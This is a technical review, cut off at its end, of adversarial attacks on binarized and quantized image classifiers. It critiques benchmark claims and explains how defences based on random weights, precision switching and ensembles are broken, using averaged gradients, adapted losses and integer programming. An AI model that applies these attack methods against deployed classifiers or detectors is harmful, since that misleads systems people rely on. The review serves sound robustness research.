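*ARBiBench*, which Peng Zhao and colleagues released in December 2023, covers more attacks than the earlier studies of binarized networks it lists. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 in full precision and with seven binarization methods, from the plain BNN of Courbariaux and colleagues to recent designs such as ReActNet, which learns the threshold of each sign function. They ran FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool as well as the six black-box attacks above. They allowed SPSA, NATTACK and the two decision-based attacks 10,000 queries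 each, and Square Attack 5,000.

Zhao and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by accuracy on unchanged images, so a network that falls from 90 to 45 percent scores 50. On CIFAR-10 this division changes the results little, because the binarized networks classify 90.3 to 91.7 percent of unchanged images correctly and the full-precision network classifies 93.7 percent correctly. The table gives the normalized figures, in percent, for a budget of 0.03. The last column shows the lowest result from any attack on each network.

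| CIFAR-10 | PGD | NATTACK | Boundary | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.87 | 7.10 | 63.67 | 7.10 |
| Plain BNN | 2.83 | 1.34 | 74.50 | 1.34 |
| XNOR-Net | 2.47 | 2.00 | 71.40 | 2.00 |
| DoReFa | 0.96 | 2.36 | 69.96 | 0.96 |
| Bi-Real Net | 1.90 | 5.11 | 68.09 | 1.90 |
| XNOR-Net++ | 4.64 | 3.45 | 72.20 | 3.45 |
| ReActNet | 0.00 | 15.91 | 69.89 | 0.00 |
| ReCU | 0.00 | 8.75 | 74.84 | 0.00 |

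Zhao and colleagues average the results within each kind of attack. They conclude from these averages that binarized networks on CIFAR-10 are less robust than full-precision networks to white-box attacks but more robust to black-box attacks.

The second conclusion doesn't follow, because every attack that happens to fail on a network raises its average. Only each network's lowest result matters here. By that measure, the full-precision network keeps 7.10 percent and the seven binarized networks keep between 0 and 3.45 percent. The plain BNN's 74.50 percent under the Boundary attack is almost no evidence of robustness, since NATTACK found adversarial changes within the same budget for nearly all the images. NATTACK's result of 1.34 percent is only about six images, because it ran on just 500, but PGD ran on the full test set and left only 2.83 percent.

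The claim that binarized networks are more robust than full-precision ones is weakly supported even for black-box attacks alone. Under NATTACK, five of the seven binarized networks were less accurate than the full-precision network. The same five also had lower average accuracy across the three score-based attacks, at 24 to 26 percent against 28 percent. The claimed advantage on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from one decision-based attack, the Evolutionary attack, which reduced the full-precision network to 37.79 percent accuracy but left the binarized ones at 79 to 82 percent.

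An attacker who sees only labels and has 10,000 queries does seem to have a harder time with a binarized network. Zhao and colleagues, like Vemparala and colleagues before them, attribute this to the smaller image regions that drive a binarized network's prediction. But they found the difference in region size less pronounced on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, while the robustness gap under the Evolutionary attack is larger on CIFAR-10. Another possible explanation, still untested, is that the decision boundary is jagged, so a successful step gives the attacker little information about the next one.

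### A full-precision network that is too hard to attack

The first conclusion, that binarized networks are less robust than full-precision ones to white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, is also doubtful, because the attacks were less effective than in other studies. PGD left the full-precision ResNet-18 with 7.87 percent accuracy, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan reduced theirs to zero with 20 steps at almost the same budget (8/255, or 0.031). FGSM left 56.68 percent, compared with 7.62 percent in their study. SPSA left 58.46 percent, although it had completely defeated Bernhard and colleagues' full-precision network at a budget of 0.03. Square Attack was also far less effective than in Gupta and Ajanthan's tests.

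When four different attacks all fall short on the same network, the cause is probably something they share, either how the network was trained or how the budget was applied. The appendix to *ARBiBench* adds to the doubt, because it gives 12.79 percent for the same network, attack and budget, and it repeats one row of results for different networks and attacks.

NATTACK also did slightly better than PGD on the full-precision network. That would suggest gradient masking in a binarized network, but here the simpler explanation is that the PGD attack was weak. A better attack would probably have brought the full-precision network down to the level of the others. The lowest values therefore refute the claim that binarized networks are more robust, but they don't show that full precision is safer. At a budget of 0.03, none of the eight networks has much robustness to compare.

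### ImageNet at a tenth of the budget

On ImageNet the white-box ranking reverses. The table again gives normalized accuracies in percent, here from 1,000 images.

| ImageNet | Budget | Full precision | Plain BNN | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.003 | 13.96 | 47.66 | 22.01 to 35.65 |
| PGD | 0.003 | 2.46 | 26.33 | 5.72 to 13.08 |
| DeepFool | 0.003 | 21.87 | 60.00 | 44.32 to 58.24 |
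| SPSA | 0.03 | 32.23 | 53.64 | 48.07 to 58.47 |
| NATTACK | 0.03 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1.49 to 5.36 |
| Square Attack | 0.03 | 0.14 | 2.80 | 1.49 to 10.39 |
| Boundary | 0.03 | 79.31 | 69.78 | 66.61 to 71.88 |
| Evolutionary | 0.03 | 49.46 | 83.94 | 79.11 to 84.03 |

The caption of the original table gives 0.03 as the budget for the white-box attacks, but the paper's text gives 0.003. The text must be right, because it also says that white-box attacks at 0.03 reduce the binarized networks' accuracy to zero. A budget of 0.003 is about three quarters of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so an ordinary image file can't store a change that small.

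Gupta and Ajanthan report that ordinary attacks succeeded completely on ImageNet. They don't give the budget for those attacks, but their other experiments allow changes of 4 or 8 pixel steps. Zhao and colleagues also find no accuracy left at 8 pixel steps, so the two papers probably agree at ordinary budgets. *ARBiBench* also ranks the networks at a budget about ten times smaller, where some accuracy remains.

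The models also differ. Gupta and Ajanthan's ImageNet networks have scaling factors in several layers, while the plain BNN, which follows Courbariaux and colleagues' design, has none. Under PGD, the plain BNN was twice as accurate as the next best network. Saturated scores may contribute to this lead, but they can't fully explain it, because the plain BNN also leads under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which use the scores before the softmax. Under Carlini-Wagner, it kept 68.22 percent accuracy, compared with 26.62 percent for the full-precision network.

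Some of the advantage at this tiny budget could be real, because rounding absorbs small changes best. Results from attacks that use no gradients also suggest this. As the budget grew, NATTACK and Square Attack reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to zero faster than that of the binarized networks. Even at a budget of 0.03, Square Attack left ReActNet with 10.39 percent accuracy and the full-precision network with 0.14 percent, although white-box attacks remove this remaining accuracy.

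Normalization makes the binarized networks look somewhat better. They classify only 54 to 60 percent of unchanged ImageNet images correctly, compared with 69 percent for full precision, and the images they get right are presumably easier ones, which tend to lie further from a class boundary. The ranking under PGD is the same without normalization, since the plain BNN's score corresponds to about 14 percent of all images and the full-precision network's to under 2 percent. However, XNOR-Net did worse than the full-precision network under the weakest FGSM attack that Vemparala and colleagues tried.

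To find out why the two datasets disagree, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-10, a set with ten broad classes such as fish and birds and as many images as CIFAR-10. They compared the plain BNN with full precision under PGD and changed one thing at a time:

- With 6,000 training images per class, full precision was more robust. As they reduced the number to 1,200, the BNN overtook it.
- Full precision stayed ahead at image sizes of 224, 128 and 32 pixels.
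- With both networks at a quarter of their normal width, the gap almost closed, and at an eighth the BNN was ahead.

They conclude that binarized networks gain robustness when data per class or network capacity is scarce. This is a useful lead, but the test used only PGD and a network without scaling factors, the combination most likely to suffer from masked gradients. Galloway and colleagues also found that an unscaled binary network looked more robust as it got wider. Repeating the comparison with NATTACK or PGD++ would show whether robustness changed or only gradient quality.

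### Attacking one binarized network through another

Transfer matters in practice because of how companies deploy these networks. Bernhard and colleagues describe an attacker who knows a published full-precision network and wants to fool a quantized version of it on a phone. If adversarial examples made for the full-precision network didn't also fool the quantized version, quantization would provide some protection.

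Adversarial examples usually transfer poorly from full-precision networks to binarized ones. Zhao and colleagues found that SI-NI-FGSM examples made on the full-precision network had little effect on the seven binarized networks, on both datasets. But examples made on one binarized network worked well on the others, and those from ReActNet and ReCU transferred especially well on CIFAR-10. An attacker can therefore get around the protection by training any binarized network on similar data. Bernhard and colleagues had already noted that an attacker could guess the optimization from the hardware and build a quantized surrogate.

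The two studies disagree about transfer in the opposite direction, from binarized to full-precision networks. On CIFAR-10, the examples that Zhao and colleagues made from binarized networks with SI-NI-FGSM severely reduced the full-precision network's accuracy, while those that Bernhard and colleagues made with BIM barely affected it. SI-NI-FGSM, unlike BIM, is designed to produce examples that transfer, which may account for the difference.

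Bernhard and colleagues also tried to make adversarial examples transfer better by requiring the Carlini-Wagner attack to push the wrong class ahead by a margin κ of 5 to 25. Transfer improved between networks of 2 bits or more, but the attack had to change the images more. When the surrogate was fully binarized, the margin was hard to reach with a small change, and the resulting images were visibly altered.

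### From one bit to eight

Bernhard and colleagues also provide the most informative comparison across bit widths, because they ran two gradient-free attacks on the same networks. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are percentages for networks with both weights and activations rounded. FGSM and SPSA had a budget of 0.03.

| | 32 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 89 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 79 |
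| FGSM | 12 | 18 | 17 | 19 | 66 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| ZOO | 0 | 73 | 76 | 83 | 56 |

ZOO lowers the 2-bit network's accuracy only from 87 to 83 percent, while SPSA lowers it to zero. Both attacks use only the network's outputs, so knowing that an attack is "black-box" is little help in judging how good a test it is. SPSA is far more likely to move an activation to another rounding level, because it nudges every pixel at once rather than one value at a time. For a filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, random nudges to all 27 values typically move the filter's sum about five times as far as a nudge of the same size to one value, and the sums elsewhere in the image move at the same time. When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights, ZOO reduced the accuracy to zero at every bit width.

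On SVHN, accuracy under SPSA falls more gradually as precision increases, from 40 percent with one bit to 14 with two, 7 with three, 4 with four and 1 in full precision. This could mean either that coarser rounding absorbs a little more of the change to the input or that it makes SPSA's gradient estimates noisier.

*Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Rakin et al., 2018) proposed low-bit activations as a defence and reported much better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its black-box tests used ZOO and a substitute network. ZOO fails on rounded activations whether or not the network is robust, so only the substitute-network test gives the claim much support.

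Two benchmarks from 2023 report a more consistent benefit from fewer bits. In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues tested networks at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits under small attack budgets and found nearly all of them more robust than full-precision networks. For ResNet-18, robustness rose as the number of bits fell. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* reports the same ordering for ResNet-18. However, it gives no 2-bit result for PACT, the most robust of its three quantization methods, because the 2-bit PACT network reached only 2.61 percent accuracy on unchanged images.

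Both benchmarks use small budgets, so they needn't contradict the 2- to 4-bit results of Bernhard and colleagues at 0.03. They resemble the ImageNet results at 0.003, and all three sets of results would follow if rounding absorbs small changes but not larger ones. In the benchmarks, networks quantized with LSQ, which learns its rounding levels, did better than the others under FGSM and PGD but worse under AutoAttack, an ensemble of several stronger attacks. A ranking based on PGD would therefore have overrated them.

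Mixing precisions has not produced a reliable defence either. In *EMPIR* (2020), Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan had low-precision and full-precision networks vote on each image. They reported significantly better robustness under four attacks, with no loss of accuracy on unchanged images. Gupta and Ajanthan note that other researchers later successfully attacked this defence after a minor change to the loss function.

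*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tests networks of 2 to 32 bits against patch attacks, which can change a small area of the image by any amount. There is little reason to expect rounding to absorb changes that large. The paper proposes a training method that kept attack success low at every bit width. Attack success rose by only 1.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 percent on ImageNet when the patches were of a kind not used in training. This suggests that the protection comes from the training rather than the number of bits.

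### Ternary networks

There is little direct evidence on ternary networks. The most relevant recent experiment is in *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues, 2025). They built a stochastic ternary network small enough for a microcontroller, at 410 kilobytes compared with 4,496 for the full-precision version. The randomness is in the training, which rounds a randomly chosen share of the weights at each stage, favouring those that rounding changes least, and increases the share over time.

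The ternary network was tested against FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, Square, Boundary and ZOO attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a set of spoken commands. The results don't support a general claim of robustness. On CIFAR-10, a standard small ResNet was generally more accurate, on unchanged images and under attack. On SVHN, the ternary network did better under FGSM, PGD and Square but worse under the other three. Its clearest advantage was on speech. It also beat QUANOS, an earlier mixed-precision defence, under FGSM and PGD, but this isn't evidence in favour of ternary weights, because the full-precision network from the same study beat QUANOS too.

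Several of the attacks were weak. Square Attack ran for 10 iterations in the main comparison, but for 10,000 elsewhere in the paper. In the comparison with QUANOS, PGD took seven steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel at most 14/255 from its starting point, although the budget went up to 32/255. The version of the ternary network in that comparison also used defensive distillation with a temperature of 50, so saturated scores could explain any resistance to FGSM or PGD.

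Zakariyya and colleagues also offer a proof that their training software, QKeras, makes networks robust. It relies on Jacobian regularization, which adds the squared size of the Jacobian J to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · ‖J‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller Jacobian means that the scores react less to small changes in the input. They argue that QKeras includes this protection because backpropagation computes the Jacobian of every layer. But backpropagation does that in any network, including the full-precision one they call vulnerable, and computing a quantity doesn't make it smaller. The protection would have to come from the penalty, and the argument doesn't show that QKeras adds one.

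A fair comparison of ternary and binary networks would need the same design, training and attacks for both, and this study doesn't provide one. It reports accuracies for a plain ternary, a 2-bit and a binary network only on unchanged images. On CIFAR-10, the ternary network scored 62.13 percent, the 2-bit network 62.85 percent and the binary network 37.30 percent, while the 8-bit network scored 33.82 percent. An 8-bit network should not do so much worse than a ternary one, so some of these networks were probably trained badly.

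On CIFAR-10, SPSA and ZOO reduced the accuracy of both the 1-bit and the 2-bit weight-only networks tested by Bernhard and colleagues to zero. Ternary weights lie between the two, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to protect a network with ordinary activations.

Zero weights could still modestly improve robustness, besides making networks easier to verify. An attacker can shift a neuron's sum by at most ε times its number of nonzero weights. If half of 784 weights are zero, the largest shift at ε = 0.1 falls from 78.4 to 39.2. The sum also tends to shrink with fewer terms, but only by a factor of about 1.4 if the terms are roughly independent, so the largest shift becomes smaller relative to the sum. However, real pixels are far from independent, and training could offset the gain.

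The missing experiment would change only the rounding. Coutinho and colleagues do this for weightless networks on MNIST, varying the number of bits per input or replacing the input encoding while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They treat comparisons between whole architectures as only descriptive, because memory layout and capacity also change. They test random changes separately from deliberate attacks. For the attacks, they use transfer and simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse step to avoid getting stuck. Such a search suits ternary networks too, since their rounded activations create the same flat regions where ZOO fails.

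## Networks that draw their binary weights at random

The binarized network that best resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack in Galloway and colleagues' study draws some of its weights at random each time it classifies an image, so an attacker who computes the gradient twice for the same image gets two different results. Temperature scaling doesn't fix this, because the gradient can be noisy even when the scores are well scaled.

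### Drawing a weight

An ordinary BNN takes the sign of each stored weight w. Galloway and colleagues instead turn w into a probability with a function called the hard sigmoid,

p = min(1, max(0, (w + 1)/2))

and set the binary weight to +1 with probability p and to −1 otherwise. A stored weight of 0.2 becomes +1 in 60 percent of draws, and one of 0.9 in 95 percent. Stored weights of 1 or more always give +1. Galloway and colleagues took the rule from earlier work on training binarized networks and kept it switched on at test time as a defence. They apply it in the third convolutional layer, with one draw per forward pass, and round the activations in the usual deterministic way. These networks needed three to four times as many passes through the training data as fixed binary ones.

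For stored weights between −1 and 1, the drawn weight has average w and variance 1 − w². If a neuron adds up n inputs of −1 or +1, the random part of its sum has a standard deviation of

√((1 − w₁²) + … + (1 − wₙ²))

which is at most √n. Weights stored near −1 or +1 contribute almost nothing to this noise. Galloway and colleagues observed that stored weights tend to drift towards those two values during training, so a network can end up with much less randomness than the rule suggests.

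### Results under the Carlini-Wagner attack

The table compares random-weight networks with plain binary networks on MNIST. It shows accuracy in percent after 100 iterations of the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, and the last two rows give the average Euclidean length of the changes to the images.

| | 64 filters | 128 filters | 256 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images, fixed weights | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
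| Unchanged images, random weights | 92 | 95 | 97 |
| Attacked, fixed weights | 7 | 12 | 22 |
| Attacked, random weights | 71 | 57 | 46 |
| Length of change, fixed weights | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Length of change, random weights | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Random weights helped at every width, but the benefit shrank as the networks got larger and more accurate. The smallest network misclassified 8 percent of unchanged images and kept 71 percent accuracy under attack, while the largest misclassified 3 percent and kept 46 percent accuracy. Noise could explain both trends. Going from 64 to 256 filters gives each neuron in the third layer four times as many inputs. This doubles the noise in the neuron's sum if the stored weights are similar, but the sum itself can grow up to fourfold. The wider network is therefore less noisy relative to its sums, which makes it both more accurate and easier to attack.

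The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because the random-weight networks also have a scaling factor and the plain binary ones don't. The right control would be a scaled network with fixed weights, which the paper's table of Carlini-Wagner accuracies doesn't include.

After 1,000 attack iterations, the random-weight network with 64 filters kept 38 percent accuracy and the plain binary network kept 19 percent. The 19 percent is apparently for the plain network with 256 filters, since the 64-filter version had already fallen to 7 percent after 100 iterations. If so, the last 900 iterations lowered the plain network's accuracy by about three points and the random-weight network's by 33. The attack was still lowering the random-weight network's accuracy, so a longer run may leave it well below 38 percent.

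The Carlini-Wagner attack also has a weakness against random networks. It looks for the smallest change that works, so it tends to stop just after the wrong class takes the lead. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes its examples as abnormally close to the decision boundary. In a random network that boundary moves with every draw of the weights, so an image that barely fools one draw can easily fail to fool the next. Galloway and colleagues measured accuracy by classifying the finished images, presumably with freshly drawn weights. The small changes on the 64-filter network, 1.9 on average, would fit this explanation. An attacker could compensate by requiring the wrong class to lead by a margin, as Bernhard and colleagues did to improve transfer.

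### A different network at every step

Galloway and colleagues attribute the resistance to the network and its gradients changing at every step of an iterative attack. The direction that lowers the correct class's score in one step is unlikely to be the same in the next. In their account, an attack of n steps is effectively an attack on an ensemble of n networks, which sends the attacker on a "wild goose chase" of small random steps.

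This would be right if the gradients of different draws were unrelated, but all the draws come from the same stored weights and each has to classify most images correctly, so their gradients should agree to some extent. Suppose that a single draw gives the right sign for a given pixel with probability 0.6. Of 100 equal steps, an attack will on average take 60 in the right direction and 40 in the wrong one. The pixel ends up on the correct side of its starting point about 97 percent of the time, but on average it moves only a fifth as far as it could have. This kind of randomness slows an attack without stopping it, which is consistent with the fall from 71 to 38 percent between 100 and 1,000 iterations.

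Athalye and colleagues give a more direct remedy, which they call expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker draws k sets of weights W₁ to W_k, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average:

g = (1/k) · [∇ₓL(x; W₁) + … + ∇ₓL(x; W_k)]

Averaging the gradients from k draws leaves their common part unchanged and shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√k. Taking the majority sign instead of the average shows how quickly more draws help. For the pixel above, the majority of 11 draws is right with probability 0.75, and the majority of 101 draws with probability 0.98. If a single draw were right only 55 percent of the time, reaching 0.98 would take about 400 draws, and if it were right exactly half the time, more draws would not help.

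Averaging 101 draws at each of 100 iterations requires the attacker to compute about 10,000 gradients per attempt, ten times as many as in Galloway and colleagues' longest run. Ten draws per iteration would have required about as many as that run. Athalye and colleagues argue that extra computing time shouldn't count in a defence's favour, because a network that takes ten times longer to break is no more robust.

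### What averaging did to other random defences

Athalye and colleagues used averaging against three defences from the same 2018 conference as Galloway and colleagues' work. The defence most similar to drawing binary weights at random is stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero on every run. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. With ten draws per step, the averaging attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9 percent at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

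Another defence resized each ImageNet image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers attacked it using a fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8 percent, and considered a larger set computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the adversarial examples had overfitted to those patterns. When they drew new patterns at every step, accuracy fell to zero.

The closest technical parallel to a binarized network is a set of input repairs that are both random and non-differentiable, such as rebuilding an image from patches of clean images. The formula for g assumes that each draw has a correct gradient, but a fully binarized network supplies only a surrogate. Averaging a systematically wrong surrogate gives a precise estimate of the wrong direction. To attack these repairs, Athalye and colleagues had to combine averaging with a substitute derivative, which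 reduced accuracy to zero. That result is encouraging for someone attacking a binarized network, but a step inserted before an ordinary network distorts the gradient less than a sign function in every hidden layer does.

Testing a random defence also requires defining a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the network in ten draws out of ten. Even by this strict criterion, stochastic activation pruning kept less than 10 percent accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and random resizing kept none.

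An attacker who can keep submitting the same image may not need to alter it. Tramèr and colleagues found that a classifier with random internal variables got 5 to 10 percent of its answers wrong when they submitted the same unchanged image repeatedly. The same could happen with random binary weights. If an image comes out wrong in 5 percent of draws, 20 submissions produce at least one error 64 percent of the time. How far this applies to the 64-filter network depends on how much of its 8 percent error varies from draw to draw, which Galloway and colleagues don't report. The defender could avoid such errors by averaging the network's output over many draws, but that would remove most of the randomness meant to confuse the attacker.

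### The missing test on binary weights

*ARBiBench* says that the random approach "has been shown to exhibit fake robustness". This is probably true, but the evidence is indirect. None of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied uses random binary weights, and neither do those that Tramèr and colleagues tested. *ARBiBench* itself tested seven binarization methods but no random-weight defence. Popovic and colleagues found that defences which inject random noise into a network often owe their robustness mainly to masked gradients, but this finding is about random defences in general.

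Galloway and colleagues' own substitute attack is a useful check because it computes gradients on a separate, ordinary network, so changing weights can't distort them. The table gives MNIST accuracies in percent at a budget of 0.3. All the networks had PGD training, and both binary versions have a scaling factor, so this comparison is fairer than the one under Carlini-Wagner.

| | 64 filters | 128 filters | 256 filters |
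|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 95.8 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Binary, fixed weights | 94.7 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| Binary, random weights | 56 | 68 | 77.9 |

Random weights made the networks 18 to 39 points less accurate. Ordinary error will account for some of that difference but probably not most of it, because the random-weight networks misclassified only 3 to 8 percent of unchanged images without PGD training. The order of the widths also reversed between attacks. The 64-filter network resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack best and the substitute attack worst, as expected if gradient noise produced much of its earlier lead. This comparison is loose, however, because the Carlini-Wagner figures are for networks without PGD training.

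The random weights may have made PGD training less effective. PGD training builds its examples by following the network's gradient for many steps, and the random weights would have added noise to those steps, as they do to an attacker's. The network would then have trained on weaker examples. Galloway and colleagues themselves conclude that PGD training worked better here because it improves the decision boundary, while randomness only confuses the attacker with changing gradients.

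A direct test would be simple to run. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) evaluated several random defences with two adapted attacks. The first averaged ten gradients per step, and using more brought no significant gain. The second switched the randomness off, built adversarial examples on the resulting fixed network and used them against the random one. On a network with random binary weights, the second attack would replace each randomly drawn weight with the sign of the stored weight. The first attack may need more than ten gradients on a binarized network, since the number needed depends on how closely the gradients from different draws agree.

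### Voting across precisions

Galloway and colleagues compared their random network to an ensemble. *EMPIR* uses an actual ensemble, in which nothing is drawn at random. One full-precision network and two low-precision networks classify the same image, and the ensemble outputs the majority label. On CIFAR-10, both low-precision networks have 2-bit activations, and one has 4-bit weights while the other has 2-bit weights. None of the ensembles in the paper's main results includes a one-bit network.

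Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan reasoned that the low-precision members would provide robustness and the full-precision member would provide accuracy. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks had a budget of 0.1.

| | Full precision | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13.4 | 48.5 |
| FGSM | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| BIM | 12.0 | 24.6 |
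| PGD | 10.7 | 13.6 |

They summarize this as a 15.2-point gain in average accuracy under attack. Most of that gain comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no perturbation budget. Under PGD, the gain is about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, but it is larger on MNIST, where accuracy rose from 0.8 to 17.5 percent.

Some of the benefit comes from voting alone. On MNIST, a single full-precision network kept 14.3 percent accuracy under FGSM, while a vote among three full-precision networks kept 31 percent. Three low-precision networks kept 56.9 percent, and the chosen mixture of full- and low-precision networks kept 67.1 percent. Since the mixture did better than three low-precision networks, low precision can't be the only reason FGSM was less effective.

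The gradient they gave the attacker may also have contributed. A majority vote has no gradient, so they averaged the gradients of only the members that voted for the winning class. As members change their votes during the attack, the gradient can come from a different group of members.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced this with the simplest loss they could think of. They averaged the class probabilities of all three members,

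f(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x)] / 3

and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of that average. EMPIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5 percent at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the budget at which Sen and colleagues had reported 13.6. Tramèr and colleagues were surprised that it worked so well, because the loss doesn't quite match the defence. Fooling two members is enough to win the vote, and the averaged loss wastes effort on the third. They also used 100 steps where the original evaluation used 40, so the new loss may not deserve all the credit.

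*EMPIR* also reports that the ensemble did better on CIFAR-10 than a network with PGD adversarial training. But that network's training used a budget of 0.3, three times the test budget, and its accuracy under PGD was only 8.5 percent, lower than the undefended network's. This baseline is too weak to show that the ensemble has any advantage over adversarial training.

### Switching precision at random

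A defender can run a network at one precision and keep the choice secret until the image arrives, instead of running several precisions and taking a vote. In *Double-Win Quant*, Fu and colleagues (2021) rounded an adversarially trained network to different precisions and found that adversarial examples made at one precision transfer poorly to the others. Their defence therefore picks a precision at random for each prediction, and they also switch precisions at random during training. They report much better robustness than full-precision networks have.

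Because the network was adversarially trained, it would keep some robustness even if random switching added nothing. Athalye and colleagues found that combining adversarial training with a defence that encoded each pixel as a string of bits worked less well than adversarial training alone, and that a defence that cleaned up the image with a generative model added nothing to adversarial training. Judging random switching therefore requires comparing it with the same adversarially trained network at its best fixed precision, under an attack that accounts for the switching.

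*Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks* (2019) trained a single network that can run at five precisions, attacked it at each with one step of FGSM at a budget of 0.007, and classified the adversarial examples at every precision. The results can be used to estimate the benefit of switching alone. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column is the row average, which is the expected accuracy under attack of a network that picks its precision at random with equal probability.

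| Attack made at | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 75.7 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| 2 bits | 79.5 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| 4 bits | 81.2 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| 8 bits | 81.6 | 78.7 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| 32 bits | 82.0 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 78.9 |

An attacker who builds adversarial examples at 4 bits leaves the switching network with 76.5 percent accuracy. A network that always ran at one bit would keep at least 75.7 percent under any of these attacks, so switching gains less than a percentage point. It gains so little because adversarial examples transfer well between 4, 8 and 32 bits. A network that switched only between 1 and 32 bits would keep 78.5 percent, a gain of about three points. Even that gain assumes an attacker who builds each example at a single precision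 and takes a single step.

A better attacker would average over the precisions. Random binary weights allow too many possible networks to enumerate, so the attacker has to sample. A network with five precisions has only five versions, so the attacker can compute all five gradients at each step and average them exactly. The attack's success depends on whether one small change can fool most versions at once. Poor transfer between precisions doesn't rule this out, since examples made at one precision transfer poorly partly because the attack optimized them only for that precision.

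*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to speech recognition, picking the precision at random for each prediction. It also runs a recording at several precisions and flags it as adversarial if the outputs differ too much. The paper reports better robustness across several models, languages and attacks, and resistance to attacks adapted to the defence.

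Tramèr and colleagues had earlier broken a speech defence that relied on a similar comparison. It transcribed a recording and a part of it cut at a random point, and raised an alarm if the two transcripts disagreed. They built each adversarial recording to work when cut a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and found that it also worked at the points in between. Every attack produced the transcript they wanted and escaped detection. The typical change to a recording was 46 units on a 16-bit scale, only slightly larger than the 41 needed against an undefended recognizer. They concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled reason to use it. The equivalent attack on Pizarro and colleagues' defence would optimize one recording against all the available precisions together, which would also keep the outputs close enough to avoid the alarm.

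## Attacks by integer programming

Every attack described so far can miss an adversarial example that exists. If a BNN's weights are fixed, an attacker can write the network as a list of linear constraints and use a solver to search for the best possible perturbation. If the solver finishes, it has either found a perturbation that works or shown that none exists for the chosen target class. Khalil and colleagues, who had found the surrogate gradient misleading, built an attack this way. The attack needs no gradients or softmax, so saturation and bad surrogate derivatives can't weaken it, but it takes a lot of computing time.

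### The network as a set of linear constraints

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some of the variables must also be whole numbers. A trained BNN can be written exactly as a MILP. Its weighted sums are linear, and so is batch normalization once its constants are fixed. The sign function isn't linear, but it has only two outputs, so each neuron's output can be represented by a variable that is either 0 or 1. Other researchers had already written ReLU networks as MILPs, but a smooth activation function such as tanh would need an approximation.

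In Khalil and colleagues' program, the attacker chooses a change pᵢ for each pixel xᵢ. Neuron j in layer l has a sum aₗⱼ before the sign function and a variable hₗⱼ, which is 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The attacker picks a target class and maximizes its lead over the class that the network currently predicts:

a(target) − a(prediction)

A positive value means that the attack has succeeded. The first constraints compute the sums, from the pixels in the first hidden layer and from the previous layer's outputs after that:

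a₁ⱼ = Σᵢ w₁ᵢⱼ · (xᵢ + pᵢ)

aₗⱼ = Σᵢ wₗᵢⱼ · (2hₗ₋₁,ᵢ − 1)

The expression 2h − 1 turns 0 and 1 back into −1 and +1. Two further constraints connect each h to its sum:

aₗⱼ ≤ Uₗⱼ · hₗⱼ

aₗⱼ ≥ Lₗⱼ · (1 − hₗⱼ)

L and U are lower and upper bounds on the sum. If h is 1, the sum must lie between 0 and U, and if h is 0, it must lie between L and 0. These are called big-M constraints, after the large constant M that usually replaces L and U. Each pᵢ must also lie between −ε and ε, and each changed pixel must stay between 0 and 1.

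A sum of exactly zero satisfies both cases. The real network then outputs +1, but the program also allows h = 0, so the solver may return a perturbation that makes a sum zero without fooling the network. The attacker can check for this by running the perturbed image through the network. A proof that no attack exists remains valid, because the overlap only adds solutions to the program.

### A network with two hidden neurons

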